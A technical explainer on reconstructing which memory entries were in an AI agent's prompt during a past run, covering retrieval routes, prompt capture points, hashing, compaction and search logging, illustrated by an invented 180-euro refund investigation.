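# Reconstructing which memory entries were active in a past agent run

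## What it means for a memory entry to be active

Many AI agents keep notes between sessions. An agent here is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps and calls tools, for example to search a database or issue a payment. Its notes may record a customer's preference, a company rule, a summary of an earlier conversation or a procedure that worked last time. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next and works only from the text it receives in each call. A note from Monday can therefore affect a decision on Friday only if software puts the note, or something derived from it, into the model's input on Friday. Training on old conversations can also change later behaviour, but it alters the model's parameters and leaves no separate note to inspect. When someone questions the decision afterwards, an investigator has to establish which notes were in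 the model's input and how they were worded, although people and software may have edited, merged or deleted them since.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey, defines an always-on agent as one whose current behavior depends on information kept from earlier work as well as on the present task and prompt. Examples include a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks and a support agent that carries a case across many sessions and operators. The survey coded 435 works, intended to map the field rather than cover it completely, and found more research on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing, recovering or relinquishing it. Auditing how an agent used its memory falls into the less-studied group.

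A *memory entry* is one stored item (a fact, a note, a summary, a section of a file) that outlasts the session in which the agent or a person wrote it. The *memory store* is the database, index or set of files that holds the entries. A *run* is one execution of an agent on a task, and it usually consists of several model calls. The *harness* is the software that assembles the model's input, calls the model and carries out its tool requests. The *rendered prompt* is the complete input of one model call, after the harness has filled in all templates, memory and history.

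These definitions exclude data that exists only during a run. *Agent Memory Inside the Harness* (2026), a guide by the database vendor MongoDB, separates this data, such as the checkpoint from which a crashed run resumes, from memory that later sessions read. It calls confusing the two the most common architectural mistake in this area.

### Four routes into the prompt

Some harnesses load the same files at the start of every run. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, describes two kinds of memory: CLAUDE.md files, which people write, and an automatic memory, which the agent writes for itself and indexes in a file named MEMORY.md. Both enter the model's input at the start of every conversation, without a search or a test of relevance. A CLAUDE.md file that loads at launch is included whole, up to 4 MiB. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25KB of MEMORY.md,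 whichever comes first. Longer notes are kept in separate topic files, which enter the input only when the model opens them with its ordinary file tools. Memory loaded at the start is the simplest kind for an investigator to reconstruct, because any file that loaded was in the input. The investigator still has to establish which version of the file loaded and where any cutoff fell.

Other harnesses search the store before the model receives any input. The Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's framework for building agents, can connect to Memory Bank, a managed memory store. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank quickstart with Agent Development Kit* describes a component, PreloadMemoryTool, that retrieves entries at the start of each turn and adds them to the system instruction, the part of the prompt that holds the developer's standing directions. The tool searches even when the user's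 message doesn't call for memory, and it may find no entries.

The same kit also lets the model request a search. With LoadMemoryTool, the harness searches memory only when the model issues a tool call containing a query, and it returns the results as the tool's response. *Memory*, a page in Google's ADK documentation, gives "discussion project X last week" as an example query. Because the model decides whether to search, some runs will contain no memory search even though the store was full of relevant entries. The model also writes the query, so someone reconstructing the run can't reliably derive it from the user's message. Google Cloud's sample agent, a voice assistant for a car, has both tools, so an entry could reach its prompt by either route in the same run.

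The provider's own servers can also add memory to the prompt. In Foundry Agent Service, Microsoft's platform for running agents on Azure, a developer can turn on memory, which is still in preview, by attaching a memory search tool to an agent. According to Microsoft, the service then injects static memories (chiefly the user's profile) at the start of each conversation and retrieves contextual memories on every turn, based on the latest messages. Microsoft (2026) has since also described procedural memories, which record how the agent completed earlier tasks and which the service injects when a similar task comes up.

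This method works much like ADK's automatic search, except that the service holds the rendered prompt. In Microsoft's sample code, a user first mentions liking dark roast, then asks the agent in a new conversation to order "my usual coffee". The developer's second request contains the user's new message, an identifier for the conversation and a reference to the agent. It doesn't contain the preference for dark roast, because the service adds that later. A company that logged every request it sent would therefore still lack the memory text unless the service returned it. Users of consumer products have a similar problem. ChatGPT can list Sources below a response, such as a saved memory or a past chat, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the list may not show every factor that shaped the response.

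### How a search picks entries

Memory searches vary in sophistication. The simplest service in ADK matches keywords, and Google recommends it only for prototypes and tests. Most production systems compare meanings instead, with the help of embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The store keeps a vector for each entry. When a query arrives, the same model converts it into a vector *q*, and the search scores each entry's vector *e*, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

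cos(*q*, *e*) = (*q* · *e*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*e*‖)

A top-k search returns the *k* entries that score highest. A code sample in Google's documentation sets *k* to 5 and adds a distance threshold of 0.6, so the search returns up to five entries, all within that distance of the query. Whether an entry is returned therefore depends on the other stored entries as well as on its own text. For example, an entry ranked fifth drops out of the results when someone stores a closer one.

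Some lookups retrieve memories without comparing their meaning to a query. A note on the user's accessibility needs may be useful in every conversation, even when the user asks about something unrelated, such as coffee. Microsoft therefore lets developers request a user's profile memories by naming the user, without any query text.

### From stored to influential

A memory entry that depends on search to reach the prompt can pass through five stages: it is stored, a search considers it, the search returns it, the harness places it in the prompt, and it influences the output. An entry can stop at any stage, and evidence that it reached one stage usually doesn't show whether it reached the next.

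A *snapshot* (a copy of the store at one moment) or a *change log* (an append-only record of every creation, edit and deletion) can show whether an entry was in the store at a given moment and how it was worded. The current store often cannot, because software rewrites entries without anyone asking. Microsoft explains that Foundry uses language models to merge similar memories and resolve conflicts between them. ChatGPT has a background process that revises memories over time. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July, which after the trip becomes a memory that the user went there.

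A search considers only part of the store. Memory Bank files entries by user and application together, and Foundry partitions them by a scope setting, so an entry filed under the wrong user cannot be retrieved, however well it matches. Filters can also lose entries that belong to the right user. MongoDB warns that filtering after the vector search may discard most of the matches, and that naive filtering beforehand breaks the graph structure the index uses to find neighbours quickly.

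The index can also lag behind the store. AI Engineer's *Agent memory*, a guide based largely on conference talks, describes an engine in which a direct read of a memory file returns an edit before the search does. MongoDB describes a query that returns a deleted entry because the index has not yet been updated. The evidence for this stage is therefore the search's settings and the state of its index at the time, and a snapshot of the entries alone would contain neither.

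The *returned entries* are the entries that a search gave back to the harness. A record of the search's response, made at the time, can establish which entries came back and in what order, but not what the harness did with them. The harness may drop entries to save space, shorten them or reformat them. One sample tool in Google's documentation keeps the text of each returned entry but discards any author and timestamp, so the model receives the text with no indication of its age. To know what the model received, an investigator needs the rendered prompt or enough records to rebuild it.

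Influence is a different kind of fact from the other four. An entry in the prompt may have had no effect, or not the intended one. AI Engineer reports an experiment in which Stefania Druga gave the model the record already known to be relevant to each task, and the model still sometimes ignored or misused it. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that the text of a CLAUDE.md file is context with no guarantee of strict compliance, and that the model may arbitrarily follow either of two conflicting instructions. Even a complete log of inputs cannot show that an entry changed the output, so establishing influence takes experiments, typically repeated model calls with and without the entry.

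Monitoring software often gathers evidence about several stages in one place. It records a run as a *trace*, which consists of *spans*. Each span records one operation, such as a model call or a memory search, with its start and end times and any details the developer chose to attach. The span for a memory search may contain the full text of every returned entry, or only the search's duration and the number of results. In the second case, the span shows that a search took place but not which entries it returned.

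### Active, by version and by model call

An *active entry* is one whose text, in a particular version, appeared in the rendered prompt of at least one model call in the run.

If an entry counts as active when its text was in a prompt, then whether it was active has a definite answer, even when the records needed to find it are gone. Counting every returned entry instead would include entries that the harness dropped before the model received them, and would leave out every file that loads without a search. If only influential entries counted, identifying them would require experiments, and the results might be disputable. The prompt-based definition is broad. All 200 lines that Claude Code loads from a MEMORY.md file are active, even if 199 of them had nothing to do with the task. But an entry that was never in any of a run's prompts can be ruled out as a direct influence on that run, which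 is often what an investigator most needs to know.

The definition mentions a version because an entry's meaning can change while its identifier stays the same. In an example from Google Cloud's quickstart, a driver tells the car's assistant that 71 degrees is comfortable, and Memory Bank stores "I like the temperature 71 degrees". In a later session, the driver asks for it to be warmer in the mornings. The harness retrieves the entry at the start of that turn, and the model acts on the old wording. Memory Bank rewrites the entry to include the exception for mornings only after the reply. Someone who opened the store a minute later would therefore see wording that the model did not have during that turn. Microsoft's Foundry can take longer to update an entry, because it doesn't write to memory until a conversation has been inactive for a set period, five minutes by default.

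The text stored in a memory file can differ from the text placed in the model's context, even when nobody edits the file. Claude Code strips block-level HTML comments, which Anthropic suggests using for notes to human maintainers, from a CLAUDE.md file before loading it at launch. If the model later opens the same file with its file-reading tool, the comments are included, so a single run can contain both versions.

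That is also a reason to specify the model call. The contents of the prompt change as a run goes on, and Claude Code shows several ways in which this happens:

- A CLAUDE.md file in a subdirectory loads only once the model works with another file there, so its text is missing from all earlier calls.
- When the conversation grows too long, the harness compacts it, replacing older messages with a summary. Claude Code then reads the project's main CLAUDE.md file from disk again. If someone edited the file during the session, the calls before and after compaction contain different versions.
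- The main conversation's automatic memory does not go to subagents, the helper agents to which Claude Code delegates parts of a task, unless the subagent is a fork that inherits the whole conversation.

An entry returned by a tool call stays in the conversation history, and so remains active in later model calls, until compaction removes it. If the compaction summary restates the entry in other words, the case is borderline. On a strict reading the entry is no longer active, but its content is still in the prompt, and a careful investigator would report both facts.

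Products also differ in where they put memory in the prompt. ADK's automatic search adds entries to the system instruction, whereas Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt. An investigator who had only the system prompt would find ADK's entries but miss CLAUDE.md. A complete finding names the entry, its version and the calls that included it.

### An invented case: the 180-euro refund

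Microsoft proposes memory for support agents, among other uses, with entries such as a customer's previous issues and preferred method of contact. In an invented example, a shop's support agent grants a customer a refund of 180 euros on 3 March 2026. On 20 March the shop investigates whether the agent broke the rules.

Before the model call in which the agent decides on the refund, the harness automatically searches the memory store for the three best matches. The search returns m2, m3 and m1, in that order. The harness allows 50 tokens (words or word fragments) for memory and adds whole entries in the order returned. Entry m2 takes 20 tokens and m3 takes 23, for a total of 43. Adding m1 would bring the total to 55, so the harness leaves it out.

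| Entry | Content | Tokens | Later history | What happened on 3 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | Customer's contact preference | 12 | Unchanged | Returned, but left out of the prompt |
| m2 | "Refund limit is 200 euros" | 20 | Changed to 50 euros on 8 March | Placed in the prompt |
| m3 | Customer's plan | 23 | Deleted on 12 March | Placed in the prompt |
| m4 | "Escalate refunds over 100 euros" | – | Created on 5 March | Did not exist yet |
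| m5 | Complaint about a late delivery | 15 | Unchanged | Stored, but not returned |

The active entries are m2, in its 200-euro wording, and m3. Entry m5 was in the store, but the list of results doesn't show whether the search ranked it fourth or never compared it with the query.

When the agent granted the 180-euro refund, the limit in its prompt was 200 euros, and the escalation rule did not exist until two days later. An investigator who opens the store on 20 March would wrongly conclude that the agent exceeded its limit by 130 euros and failed to escalate, because m2 now gives the limit as 50 euros and m4 requires escalation of anything over 100. The store also contains m1 and m5, but not m3, which was in the prompt. A record of the search results from 3 March would correct most of these errors, but would wrongly suggest that the model had received m1. Only the rendered prompt shows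 that the model received m2 and m3, in their original wording, and nothing else from memory. Even with the prompt, the shop would not know whether m2 was the reason for the payment, since the agent might have granted 180 euros with no limit in its input.

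## The full prompt as evidence

A complete copy of the rendered prompt is the most direct evidence of which entries were active, because the investigator doesn't have to infer what the harness did with its search results. The copy also preserves the entries' wording, so a prompt saved on 3 March would still contain the refund shop's 200-euro limit.

Companies often save records that resemble the prompt but leave out parts of it. A template has only a placeholder for the memory, and the user's message usually contains no memory, so saving both still omits the text an investigator needs. Chat transcripts also leave out text that the model received. *Claude Code Tracing* (2026), a blog post, describes routing Claude Code's traffic through a gateway and finding a system message that opens with instructions no user had typed. Some transcripts omit such text by design. Agent Client Protocol, a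 standard for connecting code editors to agents, lets an editor display the summary that replaced a long conversation, but the displayed version should exclude internal framing and instructions.

### Where to capture it

Several pieces of software handle a prompt between the harness and the model, and each can change it. Developers can copy the prompt at four points.

| Capture point | What the copy contains | What can change afterwards |
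|---|---|---|
| Framework callback | Messages in the agent framework's own format | Conversion to the provider's format, then any change by a gateway or the provider |
| Wrapper around the provider's software library | The request as the harness sends it, with tools and settings | Any change by a gateway or the provider |
| Network gateway | The request on its way to the provider | The gateway's own edits, if it copies on arrival, and the provider's |
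| Provider's server | Stored inputs or, if the provider exposes it, the rendered prompt | Nothing, if the copy is of the rendered prompt |

A callback is a function that a framework runs at a set moment. In LangChain, a framework for building agents, the *on_chat_model_start* callback runs when a chat model starts. It receives a description of the model, the messages and a run identifier that makes it easy to connect the prompt to the rest of the trace. If a handler doesn't implement this method, LangChain can fall back to a more general one and convert the messages to plain strings, so two logging tools may keep different versions of the same call.

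A wrapper can save the full request. One wrapper, claude-trace, which Simon Willison has tried, logs Claude Code's requests and responses to a folder on the user's machine. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also has a setting that copies every request either into telemetry, where the text is cut off at 60 KB by default, or into files, which have no such limit. It makes a separate copy for each attempt, because a retry may carry different parameters. Since version 2.1.274, a shared identifier has linked each response to the request that produced it, and in file mode an index links both to a message in the session transcript. An investigator can therefore start from the reply that someone complained about and open the request that produced it.

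A gateway, a server through which a company routes its model traffic, can capture requests from agents whose code the company cannot modify. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) recommends it only as a secondary capture point, partly because a gateway's copy doesn't establish whose authority the agent was acting under. Linking the copy to a run may also take extra work. For example, when Claude Code sends requests to a custom address, such as a gateway's, it omits the header that identifies the trace unless someone turns that header on.

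Vercel says that its gateway forwards calls to OpenAI's summarising service unchanged except for the model's identifier. Another gateway, LiteLLM, may change more. The *Claude Code* page of its documentation has an example that uses Anthropic's setting for clearing old tool results but sends the request to gpt-6-luna, which isn't an Anthropic model, so the gateway presumably applies or translates the setting itself. If so, a copy of the incoming request would contain text that the model never received, and the company should log the outgoing request instead.

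Only the provider has the prompt in its final form. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a post about the company's coding agent, explains that developers don't write the prompt verbatim. They supply inputs of various types, and the server decides how to arrange them. OpenAI lets developers retrieve a response and list its input items, but that list is not the rendered text. The arrangement alone rarely affects whether a memory entry was active, but additions and deletions on the server do.

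### What the provider adds and removes

Some additions to the prompt don't matter for this reconstruction. In documentation from November 2025, Anthropic said that when a request includes its memory tool, it adds an instruction to the system prompt about keeping the memory folder tidy. That instruction is not a memory entry. The entries themselves pass through the developer's software, because Claude requests file operations and the application carries them out, so a copy made on the developer's side will include them.

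Conversation history stored by the provider leaves a larger gap. With OpenAI's Responses API, a developer can send only the new message and the identifier of the previous response. The server then adds the earlier turns, and OpenAI bills their tokens as input. An entry from the first turn may therefore be active in the sixth even though the sixth request doesn't contain it. If the company logged every request and response, an investigator can follow the identifiers backwards and reassemble the history.

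OpenAI's conversation objects are harder to reconstruct. Several sessions, devices or jobs can use the same object, so one harness's log may lack items that another job added. Developers can also create and delete individual items, so the object may contain different items today than it did during the run.

When the provider retrieves memory itself, as Microsoft's Foundry does, the entries may not appear anywhere in the client's request. An investigator can still use token counts to detect that something is missing. If the refund agent had used such a service, the captured request would be at least 43 tokens shorter than the input the model processed, because entries m2 and m3 take 43 tokens. The difference would show the amount of added text but not its content. Claude Code reports cached tokens separately, so the investigator has to add them back. Usage totals can also overstate the size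 of the context. In an example from Anthropic's *Context editing*, the usage figures after a web search add up to 334,400 tokens. That total includes repeated cache reads by the search tool, and the real context may have been only 63,000 tokens.

Anthropic's server can also remove text. One setting clears old tool results once the prompt passes a threshold, by default 100,000 input tokens, and keeps the three most recent tool uses. The server does this just before the prompt reaches the model, while the developer's software keeps sending the full history. If the agent read a memory file early in a long run, every later request that the company captured would contain the file's text, even after the server had started replacing it with a placeholder. An investigator who relied on those requests would count the entry as active for too long.

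Anthropic reports how many tool uses it cleared and how many tokens they contained, but doesn't identify them. The server clears the oldest first, so an investigator can usually tell which ones were cleared. If a run has made eleven tool calls and the response reports eight cleared, the first eight results are gone, including a memory file that the agent read in its second call. Developers can exempt named tools from clearing, so the investigator also needs the settings sent with the request.

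### When a summary replaces the history

Compaction changes more of the prompt, since it replaces older turns with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two versions in which Claude writes the summary on the server. In the automatic version, the API summarizes the conversation when the input reaches a set number of tokens, then drops whatever came before the summary. If a client keeps sending the old messages, its logs will again contain text that the model no longer receives. In the on-demand version, the developer's software replaces the old messages with the summary, so later requests are closer to the prompt the model receives. Both versions let developers keep recent turns word for word, and a memory entry in those turns remains active.

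OpenAI's compaction also makes the result unreadable. When the context passes a threshold, the server shortens it partway through a response and returns an encrypted item that carries the earlier state forward. OpenAI says the item is not meant for people to interpret. Bifrost's *Compact context*, which documents a gateway with the same operation, describes the output as the original user messages followed by one encrypted item. An entry that the harness had written into a user message could therefore survive verbatim, while one from a tool result could survive only inside the encrypted item, if at all. The investigator can establish that the tool-result entry was active before compaction, but not whether its content remained afterwards.

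Summaries made by the harness are easier to check, because their text passes through the developer's own software. Anthropic offers a library function that replaces the whole message history with a summary. Its default instructions are to preserve user preferences and any promises made to the user, so a preference from memory may well reappear in the summary in different words. The compaction method can also vary between runs. *Compaction*, a page on the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, describes an automatic setting that tries the provider's own compaction and falls back to a summary if that fails. An investigator would need the run's log as well as its settings to know which method the software used.

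### Matching the text to entries

Once investigators have the prompt, they need to establish which entries its text came from. The most reliable method is to set up the harness beforehand to record this as it renders the prompt. It can write each entry's identifier and version beside the text, for example "m2, version 1", or save a separate list of the entries and their positions, which keeps the extra text out of the prompt. The version is necessary because m2 kept its identifier when its limit fell from 200 euros to 50. Investigators should still compare the text with the stored version, in case the harness shortened it.

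If the harness wrote no identifiers, the next step is to look for exact matches using hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a value of fixed length, and in practice no two different texts produce the same value. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect every version of every entry that existed before the model call, from the change log or snapshots.
2. Format each version as the harness would have done, with the same line breaks, bullets and omissions, and hash the result.
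3. Split the memory part of the prompt into separate items and hash each one.
4. Look for each item's hash among the hashes of the stored versions.

For a small store, searching the prompt for each version's text is simpler and gives the same answer. Hashes are more useful when the store is large or the company kept only hashes of old versions.

A single extra space defeats an exact match, so some text may be left over. For this, an investigator can use approximate matching. One simple measure divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in both together:

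*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Word overlap can score an entry with the wrong amount much higher than a faithful paraphrase. "Refund limit is 200 euros" shares four of six distinct words with "Refund limit is 50 euros", a score of 0.67, but only two of ten with the paraphrase "Never pay back more than 200 euros", a score of 0.2. Embeddings handle paraphrases better, but they may treat the two amounts as nearly equivalent. A person should treat an approximate match as a lead and check it, starting with numbers, dates, names and negations.

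If a compaction summary combines m2 and m3 in one sentence, no single entry will match that sentence, and the investigator can only name both as probable sources. If the store merged two entries before the run, only the merged entry was active.

Duplicates can make it unclear where a passage came from. Two entries with identical text have the same hash, and the same sentence may also appear in the user's message or in a company policy elsewhere in the prompt. The model received the same words either way, but the shop may need to know who wrote them. The text's position can help separate memory from other sources, but it cannot distinguish two identical entries unless the harness recorded their order.

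Truncated text may match several versions of an entry. If the harness had cut m2 to "Refund limit is", the fragment would match both the 200-euro and the 50-euro wording. Dates would settle this case, because the 50-euro version didn't exist until 8 March.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, treats how a record came about as one of its properties. A report should likewise state whether an identifier, a hash or a similarity score connected the prompt text to the memory entry, because the three deserve different degrees of confidence.

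### The refund prompt

Suppose the shop saved the complete prompt of the model call that approved the 180-euro refund. The prompt's memory block has two lines. One reads "Refund limit is 200 euros", and the other names the customer's plan.

If the harness labelled the lines m2 and m3, the investigator can match them to their memory entries almost immediately. Without labels, the investigator hashes the lines and uses the hashes to find m2's original wording and the deleted m3 in the change log.

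Without a change log, the result is weaker. The current m2 scores 0.67 against the first line, so an earlier version of m2 is a likely source, but nothing in the store matches the second line. The shop still knows exactly which two sentences the model had. But without the second line's entry, it has no easy way to find out who wrote that line or which other runs received it.

Entry m1, the contact preference, has not changed since 3 March, so the investigator can search for its current text. The prompt doesn't contain that text, which rules m1 out for this call. To rule it out for the whole run, the shop has to search the prompts of the other calls too. These findings hold only if the copies of the prompts are complete and the provider added no memory of its own.

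### Hashes, cuts and redactions

Full prompts contain personal data, and some companies don't keep the whole text. PromptQL, a vendor of AI tools for working with data, recommends storing a SHA-256 hash of the prompt instead. It argues that a company may later have to delete the text under European privacy law, but the hash would still prove that a specific input led to a specific result.

But a hash only lets someone confirm a guess. Suppose the shop kept the hash of the full refund prompt, along with the text of everything in the prompt except the memory block. The search had returned m2, m3 and m1. Entry m2 could have been absent or present in either of two wordings, and m3 and m1 could each have been absent or present, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 candidates. The shop can rebuild and hash all twelve prompts, and the one whose hash matches the stored hash is the prompt the harness captured.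 This works only if the text of m3, deleted on 12 March, survives somewhere and the rest of the prompt matches the original character for character. Otherwise no candidate matches, and the shop cannot tell which part was wrong.

A separate hash for each entry is more useful, since a missing entry then doesn't prevent the others from matching. It also conceals less, because anyone who suspects that an entry reads "Refund limit is … euros" can quickly hash that sentence with every amount from 1 to 10,000 and look for a match. This may help an investigator recover a lost entry, but it means hashing short, predictable text offers little privacy.

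A truncated copy of a prompt may be missing the memory entries in question. When Claude Code cuts a request at 60 KB, it marks the copy as truncated and records the original length. If the original was 300 KB, four fifths of it is missing, so an entry's absence from the copy doesn't show that it was absent from the original. If the cut removes the end of a long conversation, entries that a tool returned late in the run are especially likely to be lost.

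Redaction can do similar damage. Memory about customers is full of the names, preferences and account details that privacy filters look for. If a filter replaced every amount in the refund prompt with the word AMOUNT, the line would read "Refund limit is AMOUNT euros" and fit both versions of m2. The shop could identify the entry but not the version, which it needs to answer its question about the refund.

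### What full prompts cost to store

The other common reason for not saving full prompts is their size. Codex appends each tool call to the prompt and resends the whole prompt to the model, so the total amount of data sent grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length (InfoQ, 2026). OpenAI notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

Let the first prompt take *B* kilobytes and let each later call add *a* kilobytes. Saving all *n* prompts in full then takes

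*nB* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

kilobytes. Saving each part once takes only

*B* + *a*(*n* − 1).

For an illustration, take a first prompt of 40 kB that grows by 4 kB with each call:

| Model calls in the run | Every prompt in full | Shared parts once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 580 kB | 76 kB |
| 100 | 23.8 MB | 436 kB |
| 300 | 191.4 MB | 1.24 MB |

To rebuild a prompt from shared parts, the harness also has to record which parts each call used. Each record can consist of two hashes, 64 bytes in total, that point to the previous call's record and the one new part. For 10,000 runs of 100 calls each, full copies of the prompts would take 238 GB, while the shared parts and their records would take about 4.4 GB.

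These savings depend on the parts staying identical. If the system prompt includes the current time, it changes on every call, so the harness should store such text separately, along with any memory it retrieves afresh on every turn. Claude Code's detailed tracing, which Anthropic intends for debugging, avoids some repetition by recording the system prompt when it first appears in a session, when it changes and after compaction. This record doesn't include CLAUDE.md.

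When storage is very tight, Darinor advises hashing everything and keeping the full text of whatever would be hard to reconstruct, above all memory entries and search results. If 4 kB of the 40 kB prompt is memory that stays the same throughout the run, storing it once takes 4 kB and the hashes of 100 prompts take another 3.2 kB, or about 72 MB in total for 10,000 runs. The company would know which memory the harness inserted, but it would lose the instructions and messages around it.

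Storing each part only once also means that deleting a part leaves every prompt that used it incomplete. That may be the intended result when a customer asks the shop to erase an entry, but the shop should record which prompts are affected. The shop can check that it has rebuilt each remaining prompt correctly by comparing its hash with one made from the whole text at the time of the call.

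## Records of what memory search returned

A company that doesn't keep full prompts may still keep a record of each memory search. These records are small because they cover only a few entries and leave out the surrounding instructions and conversation. However, they don't show whether the returned entries reached the prompt, and they omit any memory that reached it without a search.

### What the record needs

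The record should include the search's settings and its results. The table shows these fields for the refund shop's search of 3 March, with invented settings.

| Field | Refund search | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Query as searched | "refund rules, 180 euros, broken lamp" | Why these entries matched |
| Filters and user scope | Customer 4417 and shop-wide rules | Whether the search considered a missing entry at all |
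| Embedding model | Model A | Whether scores from another search are comparable |
| Index version | Build 212 | Whether a recent edit was searchable yet |
| *k* and threshold | 3 and 0.3 | Whether a missing entry fell to the limit or to its score |
| Entry identifiers | m2, m3, m1 | Which stored items came back, and so who wrote them |
| Entry versions | 1, 1, 1 | Whether m2 gave the limit as 200 or 50 euros |
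| Scores | 0.92, 0.81, 0.58 | How close each entry came to the threshold |
| Ranks | 1, 2, 3 | Which entry the harness would drop first |

The logged query may differ from the one the software used. Mem0, a memory service, cleans and enriches each query before searching, according to its *Search Memory* page. Mem0 said in earlier documentation that a language model did this. Redis' memory server can use a fast model to rewrite the query, but this setting is off by default, according to Redis' *REST API Reference*. If a caller omits the query, Twilio's service infers one from the conversation. If the caller doesn't identify a conversation either, the service returns the most recent memories without relevance scores.

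*Search Improvements*, the documentation of a hybrid memory search, describes an optional form of query rewriting in which a model writes a hypothetical answer for the software to embed. For the shop, that answer might be "Customers can get refunds of up to 100 euros", where the model made up the amount. An investigator who found this sentence in the log could mistake it for a stored rule, so the log should contain the original and rewritten queries and label each.

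Long queries may also be incomplete in the trace. The code of *hirn-engine 0.1.0*, a memory engine, cuts a query to about 256 characters before writing it to the trace. Agentic AI Wiki's *Retrieval-Augmented Memory* recommends building the query from the agent's goal, its current step and its open questions, because the relevant memory often relates to the task and not to the user's phrasing. If such a query starts with the goal, the trace keeps the goal but may lose the parts that change from one step to the next.

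Settings that the caller never specified also need recording. By default, Mem0's hosted search returns up to ten entries, applies a threshold of 0.1 and hides expired entries. A log of the caller's request might contain none of these values. Looking up the defaults later isn't always reliable, because Mem0's *Search Memories* lists reranking as off by default, while a tip elsewhere in its documentation lists it as on.

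The search that ran may differ from the one the developer configured. Version 2.0.5 of Mem0's Python library added a warning for stores that don't support its keyword search, including the widely used Chroma and FAISS. With these stores, a search that was supposed to combine keywords and meaning had silently used meaning alone. An entry containing an exact order number could rank much lower as a result, so the record should include the search method that ran.

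The embedding model matters because vectors from different models aren't comparable. *Searching & Querying*, which covers an older memory system from the agent platform Letta, tells operators who change the model to export all memories, delete them and insert them again. The new copies may have new identifiers, in which case a log that contains only the old ones no longer leads to any entry. That is a good reason to save the text of returned entries, or at least a hash of it. The text also shows which version of an entry was returned if the store doesn't number versions.

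A search index can change even when the entries stay the same. According to Mem0's *Get Event*, the service may report a write as finished slightly before the signals it uses for time-related ranking are available. A new entry could therefore be searchable but rank differently a moment later. The times of the write and the search don't show which ranking applied, and repeating the search later may return a different result.

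### One search, step by step

Suppose the index contains a leftover second copy of m3, so the shop's search initially finds five items. The search then reorders them, applies its threshold and removes duplicates. The harness fits what remains into its 50-token memory allowance.

| Step | Entries in a log written after it |
|---|---|
| First candidates | m2, m5, m3, m3, m1 |
| Reranking | m2, m3, m3, m1, m5 |
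| Threshold of 0.3 | m2, m3, m3, m1 |
| Removal of duplicates | m2, m3, m1 |
| Token budget | m2, m3 |

All these logs would be accurate, but only the last would show which entries were active. The first would suggest that m5, the complaint about a late delivery, was the second-best match, although it was never included in the prompt.

**First candidates.** Real systems often draw the first candidates from several searches at once. Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, describe a memory system, Hindsight, that runs up to four. One compares meanings, one matches keywords, and one follows links from the best matches to related memories. The fourth looks for events in a particular period if the query mentions a time. Hindsight then merges the lists with reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the original scores and uses only each entry's position:

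RRF(*f*) = Σ 1 / (60 + *r*ᵢ(*f*))

Here *r*ᵢ(*f*) is the rank of entry *f* in list *i*, and a list that doesn't contain the entry adds nothing. An entry that comes first in one list and appears in no other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. An entry that comes third in two lists scores 2/63, or about 0.032, so it ranks higher. The maximum score, for an entry that comes first in all four lists, is about 0.066, so these scores shouldn't be read as cosine similarities, where 0.032 would mean a very poor match.

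**Reranking.** Hindsight next passes the merged candidates to a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and an entry together and gives the pair a new score. The new scores can completely change the order. Microsoft's search service puts the fused score and the reranking score in separate fields because they measure different things. A memory log should do the same, or at least record which step produced the score. It should also record the software version, since the Mem0 release with the keyword warning also changed how the library scales similarity scores.

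**Threshold.** In the shop's search, m5 gets a reranking score of 0.22, which is below the threshold. If the log includes rejected candidates, it shows that the search compared m5 with the query and scored it too low, which the list of results doesn't show. In an example from Agentic AI Wiki, only 3 of 30 candidates remain at this point, so a log of the first candidates would name ten times as many entries as the prompt could have contained.

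Which entries a search returns can depend on whether it removes duplicates before or after shortening its list. If this search had cut its list to three before removing duplicates, it would have kept m2 and both copies of m3, and m1 would never have reached the harness. Vectorize's Hindsight has an option to remove duplicates after ranking. Vectorize's *Recall Memories* describes a second option that drops any result a model judges unhelpful but always keeps the best one. Both options are off by default, so the record should include these settings as well.

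**Token budget.** The shop's harness applies its token budget after the search. Hindsight applies one inside the memory service, so the list it returns has already been limited to fit that budget. Vectorize's *Recall* gives the default as 4,096 tokens.

To work out which entries a budget removed, an investigator has to know the exact rule, because the same search log and budget can produce different prompts. Hindsight adds entries in order and stops at the first one that doesn't fit. If m3 had taken 35 tokens instead of 23, adding it after the 20 tokens of m2 would have exceeded the limit of 50, and Hindsight would have left only m2 in the prompt. A harness that skipped m3 and tried the next entry would have added m1, for a total of 32 tokens.

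A harness may also select entries by judgment. Mem0 advises developers to include only the returned memories that help with the current request. If a model makes that choice, nobody can recalculate it from the log. When the budget is tight, Agentic AI Wiki recommends summarizing the surviving entries in a single block. The search log then lists entries whose wording doesn't appear in the prompt.

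A search can also return text that may be missing from the store or the log. Supermemory has an option that combines several memories into new ones at search time and returns them alongside stored entries, so an investigator might not find the combined text in the store. A memory service documented by afx-team returns a separate list of "related" memories, which share tags with the top results but didn't match the query. A logger that saved only the main results would miss these, even if the harness put both lists in the prompt.

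To show which entries were included, the harness needs to save its own list of them as it renders the prompt. A company that can keep either this list or the search record, but not both, should keep the list. The search record still helps explain why an entry was missing. In the shop's case, it would show whether the contact preference was missing because the search didn't find it or because the harness ran out of space.

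### Memory that leaves no search record

An agent could rely on memory throughout a run and still leave the memory-search log empty. Letta's current system, MemFS, keeps memory as files in a git repository, which tracks changes to them. According to Letta's *MemFS*, files at the top level enter the system prompt on every turn, and the system has no index for searching by meaning unless someone adds one. The agent finds the rest with ordinary file-search and file-reading tools.

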